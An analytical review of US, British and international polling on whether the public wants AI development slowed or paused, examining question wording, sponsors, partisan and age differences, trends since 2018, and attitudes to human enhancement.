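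Support for a pause differs by sponsor. The Future of Life Institute, the AI Policy Institute and Data for Progress found between 63% and 68% in favour when respondents could not choose a stricter set of rules instead. Politico, a news organisation, found 48%. Part of this gap comes from the alternatives offered. Politico's alternative to a pause was "continued development", which sounds ordinary, while the AI Policy Institute's was a policy that left users responsible for any illegal activity. Sponsors write the questions, so it is hard to separate the effect of sponsorship from the effect of wording.

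The AI Policy Institute's description of mandatory standards also made them more appealing because it mentioned preventing bioweapons, which almost everyone favours. If a group that preferred a pause had described the same standards as rules that companies might evade, it would probably have found a smaller majority for them. To its credit, the institute published the comparison between standards and a pause as well as the more dramatic comparison with no regulation.

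Advocates also choose which polls to repeat. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, lists a March 2026 result alongside one from August 2023, in which 72% of voters preferred to slow AI down. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reports that only 8% in the 2023 poll wanted to speed AI up. The 2023 poll is too old to show what people think now.

A March 2026 Ipsos poll found that 66% of Americans agreed that AI development needs to slow down. Some of them may have agreed out of habit. If, hypothetically, 10% of respondents agree with any statement, then 62% of the others agreed (56 of the remaining 90 percentage points). A pollster could measure this habit by asking a random half of the sample whether AI development needs to speed up instead. If the two halves' rates of agreement added up to well over 100%, habit would have to account for some of the agreement.

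The Ipsos figure is close to Pew's 63% from February, so people's tendency to agree with survey statements probably adds little to support for a plain statement about the pace of AI development. It may add more in the AI Policy Institute's survey, where 82% to 86% agreed with each of three statements about human control. One called for a guaranteed "off switch" on the most powerful systems, without mentioning how it would work or what it would cost.

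A poll's sample can affect its results as much as its wording. Pauketat and colleagues reported in 2024 that support for banning sentient AI was 66% in one sample and 57% in another. On the pace question, though, the type of panel seems to matter less than the answer options. Pew's probability panel and YouGov's opt-in panel gave 63% and 65% when people could say they were unsure, and 75% and 74% once the unsure were left out. Support for a pause can't be compared across panels in this way because the pollsters asked different questions. But even if the AI Policy Institute's opt-in sample understated support for a pause by nine points, the gap between the two 2024 samples, only 30% would have chosen a pause over mandatory standards, so the sample is unlikely to explain why more people chose standards.

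### Democrats and Republicans

Democrats are more likely than Republicans to say that AI is moving too fast, by 76% to 54% in the September AP-NORC poll. If Republicans made up a third of the sample, their figure would have a margin of error of about 5 points, so the true share of Republicans who say this could be slightly below half.

A poll published in October 2026 found a similar partisan divide over whether AI is bad for society. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 63% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans said it was. The poll, which used a probability panel run by Ipsos, also found that 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk that AI would lead to human extinction.

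The parties are closer on specific proposals. Data for Progress found that 72% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans supported the Sanders–Casar bill, even though its sponsors are well-known progressives. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can control it.

One reason may be that people answer a question about pace partly by judging how things are going now. President Trump has resisted calls to slow AI down, and 67% of adults in the AP-NORC poll disapproved of how he was handling AI. Democrats who dislike his approach have an extra reason to say that development is too fast, and Republicans who trust him have a reason to say it is about right. A general statement about keeping control of AI doesn't call for a judgment of the president.

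AP-NORC found that Republicans were more likely to stress economic growth and competition with other countries, while Democrats were more likely to stress environmental harm. Someone who cares more about growth or competition has more to lose from a slowdown, even if they worry as much as anyone else about losing control of AI.

The AI Policy Institute's results fit this explanation, because the party that was more supportive varied with the subject of the question. Republicans were 11 points more likely than Democrats to support export controls on AI and 9 points more likely to support national-security testing. Democrats were 6 points more likely to want government to lead on safety standards and 6 points more likely to want international coordination. The wording of a proposal can therefore affect which party seems to favor slower or safer AI.

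CBS News reports that views on AI do not closely follow partisanship and are more strongly linked to economic expectations. People who thought AI would take jobs were also more pessimistic about other aspects of it.

### Are younger or older people more worried?

Polls differ on whether younger or older Americans are more wary of AI. In the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 were more likely than people aged 60 or older to say that AI is developing too fast, by 70% to 60% according to *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026). The article describes these figures as shares who want the technology slowed, but AP-NORC did not ask that. When the AI Policy Institute asked whether people were more excited about AI or more concerned about its risks, concern instead rose steadily with age, and the difference between the youngest and oldest voters was the largest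 demographic gap in its survey.

| Poll, 2026 | Respondents | Answer | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | Registered voters, random sample | Use of AI is moving too quickly | Less likely (under 30) | More likely (65 and over) |
| AI Policy Institute, June | Likely voters, opt-in panels | More concerned than excited | 41% (18–34) | 73% (65 and over) |
| AP-NORC, September | Adults, probability panel | AI is developing too fast | 70% (under 30) | 60% (60 and over) |
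| ABC News, October | Adults, probability panel | AI is bad for society | 65% (under 30) | 53% (40 and over) |

Chance cannot explain the AI Policy Institute's 32-point gap between age groups. Even with only 200 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference would be about 13 points. AP-NORC's 10-point gap is less certain, because the margin would be around 8 points if about 350 respondents were under 30 and 700 were 60 or older. The ABC News result makes the AP-NORC pattern more believable, because it came from another probability panel and also showed younger adults to be more negative.

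A person can worry about AI without minding how fast it develops. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in Albuquerque, told the Associated Press that AI could make people lazy and weaken personal connections, but that "the speed doesn't really bother me". A younger person might instead find AI useful at work or college but feel it is arriving too quickly to plan a career around.

Some evidence suggests that young people do find AI useful. In the January Fox News poll, 45% of voters under 30 said AI had helped them personally and 28% said it had harmed them. CBS News has found that younger people are more likely than older people to say they use AI and understand it well. Their experience with AI could make them more excited about it and still leave them uneasy about its pace.

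But the type of question cannot fully explain why the polls disagree about age. Fox News asked about pace, as AP-NORC did, and found older voters more worried. ABC News did not ask about pace and found younger adults more negative.

Young people may have changed their minds during 2026. The January and June polls found older people more worried, while the September and October polls found younger people more worried. Gallup (2026) reports that Gen Z adults have become more negative towards AI even though they use it. Gallup also found that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell between 2025 and 2026, especially among people aged 18 to 29.

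Young voters may also differ from young people who do not vote. Fox News and the AI Policy Institute surveyed voters, while AP-NORC and ABC News surveyed all adults. Young adults vote less than older ones, so a sample of voters leaves out more of them. If the young nonvoters are more hostile to AI, polls of voters would understate young adults' hostility to it.

The AI Policy Institute's unusually large age gap might also partly reflect the kind of panel it used, because young people who take surveys on commercial websites may be more comfortable with technology than others their age. The youngest voters in its survey were also less cautious on policy. 50% preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review, compared with 65% of all voters, and 74% wanted an off switch, compared with 86%. Still, Fox News drew its sample at random and also found older voters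 more worried, so opt-in recruitment cannot be the whole explanation.

Other polls found little difference by age. Axios reported that in 2025 the preference for slow development was consistent across generations, and CBS News said in September 2026 that views did not closely follow age. Both results suggest that age predicts opinion less well than the AI Policy Institute's figures imply.

The available polls don't show whether people changed their minds or whether voters differ from non-voters, because the two earlier polls in the table surveyed voters and the two later ones surveyed all adults. Fox News could help by repeating its January question with the same kind of sample. If voters under 30 were now more likely than voters over 65 to say "too quickly", young voters' opinions would have shifted relative to those of older voters. If older voters were still more worried, the difference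 between voters and other adults would be the more likely explanation.

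## Has the wish for slower AI grown?

Americans are more worried about AI than they were in 2021, but most of the increase had happened by 2023. Since then, Pew's measure of concern has hardly moved, while Gallup's measure of perceived harm fell and then rose back to about its 2023 level. No major pollster seems to have published results from the same question about the pace of AI more than once, so there is no direct measure of whether more people want AI slowed than did three years ago.

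### Opinion before chatbots

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, report a baseline from before ChatGPT, a survey of 2,000 American adults that YouGov carried out in June 2018. Respondents read a short definition of AI and five examples of its uses, drawn at random from a list of 14 that included translation and disease diagnosis. When asked about developing AI, 41% supported it, 22% opposed it, 28% neither supported nor opposed it, and 10% didn't know.

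Support was weaker for "high-level machine intelligence", which the survey defined as machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. Developing it was supported by 31% and opposed by 27%. In all, 34% expected it to harm humanity, including 12% who thought the result could be extremely bad, possibly human extinction. Americans were already divided over very capable AI in 2018, and 82% agreed that AI or robots require careful management.

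None of these questions was about speed, and a person can support developing AI but want companies to do it slowly. The list of useful applications may also have raised support. The later surveys discussed here don't repeat the 2018 questions. So although supporters of AI development outnumbered opponents by almost two to one in 2018, that result can't be used as the starting point for a trend in views on pace.

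Comparing another survey from 2018 with one from 2026 could be misleading, because the earlier question apparently had no neutral option. Zhang and Dafoe cite the 2018 poll, by Northeastern University and Gallup, in which 77% expected AI to have a mostly or very positive impact over the next ten years and the other 23% all gave negative answers. In 2026, only 9% told Gallup that AI does more good than harm, while 52% chose the neutral option, that it does equal amounts of harm and good.

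### A large majority already wanted slower AI in 2023

In August 2023, YouGov polled 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute. According to Vox, 72% wanted to slow AI development and 8% preferred to speed it up. In the same poll, 82% did not trust AI companies to regulate themselves.

Only 7% of respondents identified as Hispanic, so the sample did not perfectly match the country's population. But even if the poll overstated support for slowing AI by nine points, actual support would have been 63%.

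A majority for slower AI in 2026 is therefore not evidence of a shift. In a March 2026 Ipsos poll, 66% agreed that AI development needs to slow down. This doesn't show a decline from the institute's 72%, because Ipsos asked all adults to agree or disagree with one statement, while the institute asked voters which direction they preferred.

If the 2023 question were asked again, support for slowing AI could rise by at most 28 points from its 2023 level, and only if everyone who had wanted faster AI changed sides. Much of any later change might instead be in how strongly people hold the view or whether it affects their vote.

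### Why 49% in 2023 and 64% in 2026 are not a 15-point rise

Sentience Institute's *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, which covers the AIMS survey, reports that 49% of 1,099 adults questioned in June and July 2023 said AI development was too fast. In September 2026, 64% told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. These are separate polls, and the apparent 15-point rise depends on which 2026 poll is used and on how the comparison treats people who were unsure.

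| Poll | Too fast | Fine or about right | Too slow | Not sure | Too fast, leaving out the unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentience Institute, June–July 2023 | 49% | 30% | 2% | 19% | 60% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | 75% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% | – | 65% |

If the second poll is AP-NORC's, leaving out people who were unsure reduces the rise to about 5 points. Chance alone could produce most of that rise, because the 2023 poll had a margin of error of about 3 points, which grows when a fifth of the sample is removed. If the second poll is Pew's, the rise goes back up to 15 points. If it is the September 2026 poll of registered voters, in which half said "too fast", the rise is about one point before any correction.

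The 2026 polls ranged from 50% to 71%. Differences in wording, answer options and samples can thus produce a 21-point gap in one year, larger than the supposed change over three years. The 2023 question also let people say the pace was "fine", which may be easier to accept than "about the right pace".

Pew's question is the better match for the 2023 one, because both allowed people to say they were unsure and neither was limited to the United States. The comparison makes a rise plausible, but the two organisations recruited their respondents differently, and nobody knows how much that affected the results. Asking the 2023 question again with a comparable sample would show much more reliably whether the wish for slower AI has grown.

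Other polls cannot yet show whether the wish for slower AI has grown. Fox News and The Economist/YouGov changed their questions from one poll to the next, and Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives no earlier figure for its question about whether AI was moving faster than expected.

### What the repeated questions show

Several pollsters have repeated questions about concern, harm, trust and regulation, but the answers are only indirect evidence of how fast people want AI to develop. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) has the longest series. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports on a survey in which Gallup and Bentley University have asked about AI every May since 2023. Quinnipiac University (2026) published its April 2025 and March 2026 poll results side by side.

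| Answer | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew Research Center) | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | – | – | 40% | 31% | 31% | 39% |
| Trust businesses some or a lot to use AI responsibly (Gallup) | – | – | 21% | 23% | 31% | 27% |
| AI will do more harm than good in my day-to-day life (Quinnipiac University) | – | – | – | – | 44% | 55% |
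| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI (Quinnipiac University) | – | – | – | – | 69% | 74% |

Almost all the growth in concern in Pew's surveys came between 2022 and 2023. From 2021 to 2023, the share who were more concerned than excited rose by 15 points, while the share who felt both equally fell from 45% to 36% and the share who were more excited fell from 18% to 10%. The AIMS survey, which used separate samples in 2021 and 2023, also found a significant increase in concern, according to the Sentience Institute.

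Since 2023, Pew's figure has stayed between 50% and 52%. The latest survey interviewed 3,488 adults in June 2026. Even with two simple random samples of that size, the margin of error on a change would be about 2.3 points, so the rise from 50% to 52% may be due to chance. Meanwhile, the share of adults using chatbots rose from a third in 2024 to about half, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026).

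Gallup's series changed differently from Pew's. The share saying AI does more harm than good fell nine points after 2023, stayed at that level for a year, and rose eight points in 2026. Still, each series was at about the same level in 2026 as in 2023. They may have moved differently in between because Gallup asks people to judge AI's effects, while Pew asks how its growing use in daily life makes them feel.

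Perceived harm has risen sharply since 2025 but not since 2023, so the apparent trend depends on the starting year. Quinnipiac's main questions begin in 2025, so its 11-point rise in expected harm could be a new high or, like Gallup's, a return to an earlier level.

Expectations about jobs are better evidence of a new high. Gallup found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from about 75% or slightly lower in the previous three years. In Pew's surveys, the share expecting fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. Quinnipiac found a larger rise, from 56% to 70% in less than a year.

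YouGov also asked the same question about AI's effects on society twice in 2025. In April, 36% of 1,100 adults expected the effects to be positive (*AI Uses*, 2025), and in August, 32% of 1,122 adults did (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Each poll had a margin of error of 3.9 points, which gives a margin of up to 5.5 points on the change. The four-point fall is therefore weak evidence that opinion changed.

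### Was the fall in trust more than chance?

Gallup's trust question had a similar four-point fall, from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026, but with larger samples. Bentley-Gallup (2025) interviewed 3,007 adults, and the 2026 survey interviewed 3,270, according to Gallup (2026). The standard error of the difference, which measures how much the gap between two such samples would typically vary by chance, is

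√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂)

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares and *n*₁ and *n*₂ the sample sizes. With the published figures, this is

√(0.31 × 0.69/3,007 + 0.27 × 0.73/3,270) ≈ 0.0115, or 1.15 percentage points.

The fall in trust is about 3.5 times the standard error. If trust had not changed, a gap at least this large would appear about once in 2,000 pairs of surveys.

But this calculation treats the surveys as simple random samples, and weighting makes them less precise than that. For a share near 50%, a simple random sample of 3,007 people has a margin of error of 1.8 points, while the published margin for 2025 is 2.8 points, about 1.57 times as wide. If the same factor applies to 2026, the standard error rises to 1.15 × 1.57 ≈ 1.8 points, and the fall is 2.2 times that. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in about one of every 40 pairs of surveys.

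The fall is still statistically significant by the usual standard, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5 to 7.5 points. But the published percentages are rounded, so the unrounded fall could be between 3 and 5 points. It would have to exceed about 3.5 points to remain significant. Trust probably fell, but this question alone is not strong evidence.

The formula also assumes that the two samples are independent. Gallup draws both from a standing panel, so some people may have answered in both years. Their two answers would tend to be similar, which would make the true standard error somewhat smaller and strengthen the case for a real fall. The question's wording hardly changed. Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2026* (2026) omits the opening words "In general", which were included in 2025, but this may only be a shortened version for the web.

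The other changes in Gallup's surveys are much clearer. The eight-point rise in perceived harm is more than four times its standard error after the same adjustment. So is the six-point rise in trust between 2023 and 2026, calculated with the 2023 survey's 5,458 respondents, as reported in Bentley-Gallup's *Three in Four Americans Believe AI Will Reduce Jobs*, and its published margin of 1.8 points. Americans trust businesses with AI less than they did in 2025 but more than they did in 2023, when 72% already wanted AI slowed. Support for slowing AI evidently doesn't depend only on trust in companies.

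### Fewer undecided people

Negative answers can rise because people who favored AI turned against it, or because people who had no opinion formed a negative one. Quinnipiac's figures make it possible to roughly separate the two.

Between 2025 and 2026, the share of people who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points. In net terms, about 7 of those points came from people with no opinion, whose share fell from 18% to 11%, and 4 came from people who had expected more good, whose share fell from 38% to 34%. The balance among people with an opinion also changed, but by less: the share expecting more harm rose by 8 points, from 54% to 62%.

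In another question, Quinnipiac asked whether the people and organisations leading AI development represent the respondent's interests. The share answering no rose from 37% in 2025 to 47% in 2026, while the share answering yes stayed at 5%. Most of the rise matched a fall from 54% to 46% in the share who said they didn't know enough. Among people with a view, the share answering no barely changed, from 88% to 90%.

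Answers to the question on regulation, which comes closest to measuring the wish for slower AI, changed less. The share who said the government was not doing enough rose by five points, which is close to what chance could produce if the two polls were of similar size. Among people with an opinion, the share rose from 82% to 85%. As with the 2023 question on slowing AI, so many people already took the critical side that there was little room for growth.

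Undecided people who form an opinion still matter politically, since they can now give a pollster or a candidate an answer. But they have not changed sides, and a claim that the public is turning towards slower AI usually implies that some people have.

### Stronger feelings and changing priorities

Hardly any of these trend questions measure how strongly people feel. Pew's concern question does not separate mild from severe concern. Quinnipiac found in March 2026 that 38% of adults were very concerned about AI, but it gives no earlier figure for comparison.

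Among employed adults, the share very concerned about losing their own job to AI was 8% in May 2023, 6% in April 2025 and 10% in March 2026. The share not concerned at all hardly changed from 2023 to 2025, then fell from 56% to 48%. Some workers have therefore become more worried, but nearly half are still not concerned at all, even though most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs.

The share of people who told Gallup they do not trust businesses at all to use AI responsibly, the strongest answer available, fell from 38% in 2023 to 28% in 2025. Among adults under 30, it then rose from 29% to 41% in a single year. Total distrust in that age group, which includes milder answers, rose from 70% to 80% over the same year, so the whole increase was in the strongest answer.

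The salience of AI could rise even if none of these figures changed. For example, a voter who has wanted slower AI since 2023 might now care about it more than about taxes or immigration. To detect this, pollsters would have to ask people repeatedly to rank AI against other issues, and none of the series described here does so. AI came last of 13 issues in the September 2026 poll, which suggests that its salience was still low, but one poll can't show whether it was rising.

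### Young adults have changed the most

Pew's total stayed flat, but some age groups moved in opposite directions. Among adults under 30, the share who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026. Among people aged 50 to 64, it dropped from 59% to 47% over the same period, falling in every survey.

| More concerned than excited (Pew Research Center) | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
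|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| Ages 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| Ages 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| Ages 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

Figures for age groups are less precise than those for the whole sample. If each survey included about 500 people under 30, the margin of error on a change between surveys would be roughly 6 points before weighting and perhaps 8 after. The 13-point rise since 2023 would exceed that, but the 8-point rise in the last year might not.

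Gallup's results give stronger evidence of the change among young adults. The share who say AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Perceived harm among all adults was the same in 2024 and 2025, so young people had started to turn against AI at least a year before the rest of the public. In 2018, by contrast, Zhang and Dafoe found that millennials and younger adults supported developing AI more than older generations did, even after controlling for education and income.

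The 2026 polls' disagreement about age is probably not just a result of some polls leaving out non-voters, because Pew and Gallup both survey all adults and both show young people becoming more negative about AI. But the change began well before 2026, and in Pew's June survey people aged 65 and over were still slightly more likely than people under 30 to be more concerned than excited. Young adults have mostly caught up with older people's concern about AI, but no repeated question shows whether their wish to slow it down has grown as fast.

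## What do people outside the United States want?

In Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain, as in the United States, more people want to pause the development of more powerful AI than to continue it. People in much of Asia and Latin America are more enthusiastic about AI, but the large international surveys that include them mostly cover benefits, worries and trust. There is therefore little evidence on whether the preference for a pause extends beyond these Western countries.

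### A pause leads in six Western countries

The September 2026 Politico poll in which 48% of Americans favoured a pause also covered five other countries. Public First, a London research firm, surveyed more than 2,000 people in each country on 13–15 September. Support for a pause ranged from 45.1% to 50.8%, and support for continuing from 30.6% to 39.8%, according to the Ukrainian article *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). The Greek article *Η ανησυχία για την AI εξαπλώνεται σε όλο τον κόσμο* (topontiki.gr, 2026) reports that support for a pause was highest in Britain and lowest in Germany.

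Chance is unlikely to explain the lead for a pause in any of the six countries. Even if the lowest figure for a pause and the highest figure for continuing came from the same country, the gap would be 5.3 points, and its margin of error is about 4 points for a simple random sample of 2,000. Only Britain's figure for a pause reached half, and it is too close to 50% to be sure of a majority even there, so these figures don't support the claim in Digi24's Romanian article *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* that a majority of adults want a pause.

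The answer in favour of a pause combined the claim that AI is already advanced enough with the claim that halting further development would reduce the risks. Someone who feared the risks but still hoped for better medical AI might have hesitated to choose it. The other answer was that continuing would bring "significant benefits". Respondents could not choose strict rules without a halt, the option most American voters preferred in June. The six-country poll may therefore overstate how many people would put a pause first.

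The timing may also have raised support. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) notes that the interviews took place while warnings from current and former employees of the AI company Anthropic were in the headlines. In each country, between 55% and 65% of people saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, which is more than the share who wanted to pause AI development.

In several of the countries, more people accepted than rejected falling behind other nations in AI if it meant acting more responsibly and safely. People in the European Union may find this easier to accept because almost no developers of the most advanced models are based there, so a pause would mostly stop companies elsewhere. But the United States, where many of those companies are based, was in the middle of the range in support for a pause, so having more to lose doesn't seem to reduce support much.

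### What the British have said since 2023

British pollsters have asked about advanced AI in more detail. In December 2023, YouGov measured how comfortable people were with different levels of machine intelligence, which gives a baseline from the first year after ChatGPT's release. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) has surveyed attitudes since 2021, and its *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024) presents the fourth wave. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for restrictions on superintelligence, commissioned YouGov to ask about those restrictions for its *2025 Poll Results* (2025). The polling company Opinium carried out the two most recent surveys, one for King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) and one for a radio station, reported in LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*.

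| Poll | Respondents | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 1–4 December 2023 | 2,082 adults in Great Britain | Comfort with AI more intelligent than the average human | 26% comfortable, 60% not |
| DSIT, July–August 2024 | 4,947 UK adults online | AI's impact on society | 43% positive, 33% negative, 20% neutral |
| ControlAI/YouGov, 16–17 January 2025 | 2,344 UK adults | Prohibiting AI that could become smarter than humans | 60% support |
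| King's College London/Opinium, 16–29 April 2026 | 2,000 UK adults | Closely regulating AI companies even if it slows development | 66% support |
| Politico/Public First, 13–15 September 2026 | Over 2,000 UK adults | Pausing or continuing AI development | 51% pause |
| LBC/Opinium, September 2026 | UK adults | Development of the most powerful AI systems | 37% pause until stronger safeguards exist, 18% stop altogether |

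Answers depend heavily on how intelligent the AI in question is. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 47% were comfortable with AI less intelligent than the average person, 37% with human-level AI and 26% with anything smarter. A person could expect AI to be good for society, as 43% did in the government's 2024 survey, and still reject superintelligence. UKAuthority's *DSIT tracker shows public increasingly positive about AI* describes that survey as good news for AI, but the survey offers little evidence of how people view the systems that campaigners want to stop.

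ControlAI reports that 73% of British adults favoured "halting the quick development of superintelligence", which could mean slowing the development down or stopping it. A clearer result is that 60% supported prohibiting AI that could become smarter than humans, and Perrigo (2025) used this for the headline of a report on the poll, *Brits Want to Ban ‘Smarter Than Human’ AI*. The campaign group's wording may have increased support, but just as many people had told YouGov a year earlier that they were uncomfortable with such AI. Discomfort isn't the same as wanting a ban, though the similar figures make it less likely that the wording created the opposition.

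Like Americans, the British seem much more willing to restrict the most powerful AI systems than other AI. In a 2024 UK survey by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, only 21% thought trying to create superintelligence was a good idea, and 40% had not known that leading AI companies were trying. Yet a ban on new AI research was the only policy in the survey that more people called a bad idea than a good one.

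Two professors at King's College London read their 2026 survey differently. Elena Simperl, who directs its AI institute, said "the British public isn't asking us to slow down on AI" but wants AI companies to do better. Bobby Duffy, who directs its Policy Institute, thought the public's instinct was to move more carefully. The finding that 66% wanted close regulation "even if it slows development" could support either reading, because these respondents would accept slower AI in return for control, but some of them might prefer control without a slowdown.

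The September polls included more direct questions about a halt and had similar results. If LBC's two figures are alternative answers to one question, 55% wanted to pause or stop development of the most powerful systems, compared with 51% for a pause in the Politico poll. About a third of that 55% wanted to stop development altogether. Very few Americans wanted to stop it in the September CBS News poll, but that question was about AI in general.

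None of these questions shows a trend in opinion on the pace of AI. The 43% who expected a positive impact on society in 2024 and the 24% who called AI positive for humanity in the 2026 King's survey were answering different questions. A fairer comparison comes from Ipsos, an international polling company that repeats its questions every year. *The British reserve* (2026) reports that the share of Britons who thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks fell from 46% in 2023 to 38% in 2026. With about 1,000 people in each sample, the margin of error on that change would be roughly 4 points, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

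Much of the British change may be recent. The share who were excited about AI products fell by 8 points between 2025 and 2026, to 29%, while 62% were nervous. YouGov also reported growing worry in September 2026, in *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. These results partly support the idea that British opinion is turning against AI, but the questions repeated over time don't show whether more people now want to slow AI development.

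### Nervousness rose worldwide, and so did optimism

International survey results look more favourable to AI. Stanford HAI's annual review, the *AI Index Report 2026*, uses Ipsos surveys to track opinion across about 30 countries. In 2025, Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults between 21 March and 4 April.

| Average across countries (Ipsos) | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks | 52% | 54% | 55% | 59% |
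| AI products and services make me nervous | 39% | 52% | 50% | 52% |

Nervousness about AI jumped between 2022 and 2023 and then hardly changed. In 2026 the 32-country average was 50%. Pew's measure of American concern changed in almost the same way over those years. The questions differ, but the United States seems to have been one of many countries where people became uneasy about AI soon after ChatGPT appeared. Unlike nervousness, the belief that AI does more good than harm kept growing until 2025.

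Ipsos has changed its list of countries, which could affect the averages. Adding one country would have little effect. If 29 countries averaged 55% and Ipsos added one at 80%, the average would rise by less than a point. Several changes could matter more, but they can't explain changes within one country. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of people seeing more benefits than drawbacks rose by 12 points in Germany and 10 in France.

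Germany and France also show why asking people about AI's benefits is no substitute for asking how fast it should develop. People in both countries had become more positive about AI products by 2025, yet in September 2026 more of them wanted to pause AI development than to continue it. Some may have changed their minds between the surveys. Others may like the products they have and see no need for more powerful ones, a view close to the wording of the pause option in the Politico poll. Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) also reports that many people who are excited about AI are nervous about it too.

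Trust in regulators is an even less direct measure of how fast people want AI to develop. An average of 54% across the countries surveyed trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, with Singapore at 81% and the United States lowest at 31%. A Singaporean who trusts the government might be happy with fast development, or might welcome a slowdown if the government ordered one. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. This suggests people outside the two leading AI powers have limited confidence in the governments best placed to slow AI down.

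One multi-country survey did ask people to choose between using AI to advance science, medicine and other fields and protecting industries through regulation. Ipsos conducted it for Google in 21 countries and published the results in January (Ipsos, 2026). Overall, 58% chose the advances and 41% chose protection. In Britain, the split was 54% to 46%.

That result is compatible with British support for a pause. Google's question linked AI progress to medicine, and regulation to protecting industries rather than protecting people from dangerous systems. People can want new medicines from AI and also want companies to stop building superintelligence. Both polls still warrant caution, because Google sells AI, ControlAI wants to restrict it, and each got a majority for the answer that suited it.

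### China and India

China is the clearest contrast with the West. In the 2025 Ipsos survey, people in China and Indonesia were the most excited about AI products, and fewer than half in either country were nervous. More than 80% of Chinese respondents expected AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years, and 78% thought it would save them time. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of earlier surveys, also found that people in China and India were often more positive than people in the United States and Britain.

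Indian opinion is more mixed. Nervousness about AI rose by 14 points between 2024 and 2025, the largest increase in any country Ipsos surveyed, while excitement rose by only 2. In the Google survey, 54% of Indians preferred protecting industries to advancing science and medicine with AI. On that question, they favoured rapid progress less than the British did.

High enthusiasm in both countries may partly reflect who takes online surveys. Panel members need internet access and usually have to be comfortable answering written questions on a screen. Where many rural or less educated people are offline, the panel will contain too many young, educated city dwellers, who are also more likely to use AI at work. Stanford HAI warns of this bias in a University of Melbourne survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, in which over 80% of employees in India and China said they regularly used AI at work.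 In Nigeria, for instance, the respondents were disproportionately urban and educated.

Oversampling educated city dwellers can have a large effect on a poll's result. Suppose that in a hypothetical country they make up 30% of the population, and 80% of them are excited about AI, compared with 50% of everyone else. The true national figure is 59% (0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 50), but a poll would show 71% if educated city dwellers made up 70% of its sample. Weighting can correct this only if the rural people in the panel think like those outside it.

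British data suggest that online surveys may not represent the whole public. DSIT's 2024 survey included a separate telephone sample of people who hardly use digital technology, and only 42% of them trusted academic researchers, compared with 76% of the online sample. The online sample also seems to have contained too many AI users. About six in ten said they had used a chatbot in the previous three months. DSIT (2026), which invited people from randomly chosen addresses and let them answer on paper, found that 56% had used AI that produces text or speech, even though it took place more than a year later, when use had probably grown. If online recruitment can overstate AI use in Britain, where 95% of adults are online, it could overstate it by much more in India.

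But unrepresentative samples probably don't explain the whole difference between countries. The Melbourne researchers report that the differences in their survey remained after they controlled for age and education. The bias also doesn't easily explain India's 14-point rise in nervousness, because a sample that leaned towards educated city dwellers in both years would affect both figures. If Ipsos recruited similar people each time, the rise would mean some of the Indians most familiar with AI had become more worried about it.

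## Do people want human intelligence augmented?

Most Americans approve of brain implants and gene editing as medical treatments, and of screening embryos for disease. Far fewer want these technologies used to make people more intelligent, and no survey shows that support is growing. No pollster appears to have asked people to choose between making humans smarter and developing AI quickly. Assistive AI seems more popular than human enhancement, but people can want assistive AI whether they favor fast or slow AI development.

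### Brain chips and gene editing

Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement* reports the largest survey of opinion on enhancement, which polled 10,260 American adults in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared. Some questions described a goal without specifying how it would be achieved. When Pew asked in one of these about techniques that would let some people process information far more quickly and accurately, 47% said they would be at least somewhat excited, and fewer said they would be concerned.

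Pew also asked about one way to reach that goal, a computer chip surgically implanted in the brain. Only 13% thought widespread use would be a good idea for society, while 56% called it a bad idea and 31% took no position. Most respondents (78%) would not want one for themselves.

These figures are not directly comparable, because people can be excited about a possibility without thinking it would be good for society. Still, the 34-point gap suggests that many people like the idea of quicker thinking but not the means. Other answers support this, as 59% would find brain chips more acceptable if people could turn the effects on and off, and 53% would if implanting them did not require surgery.

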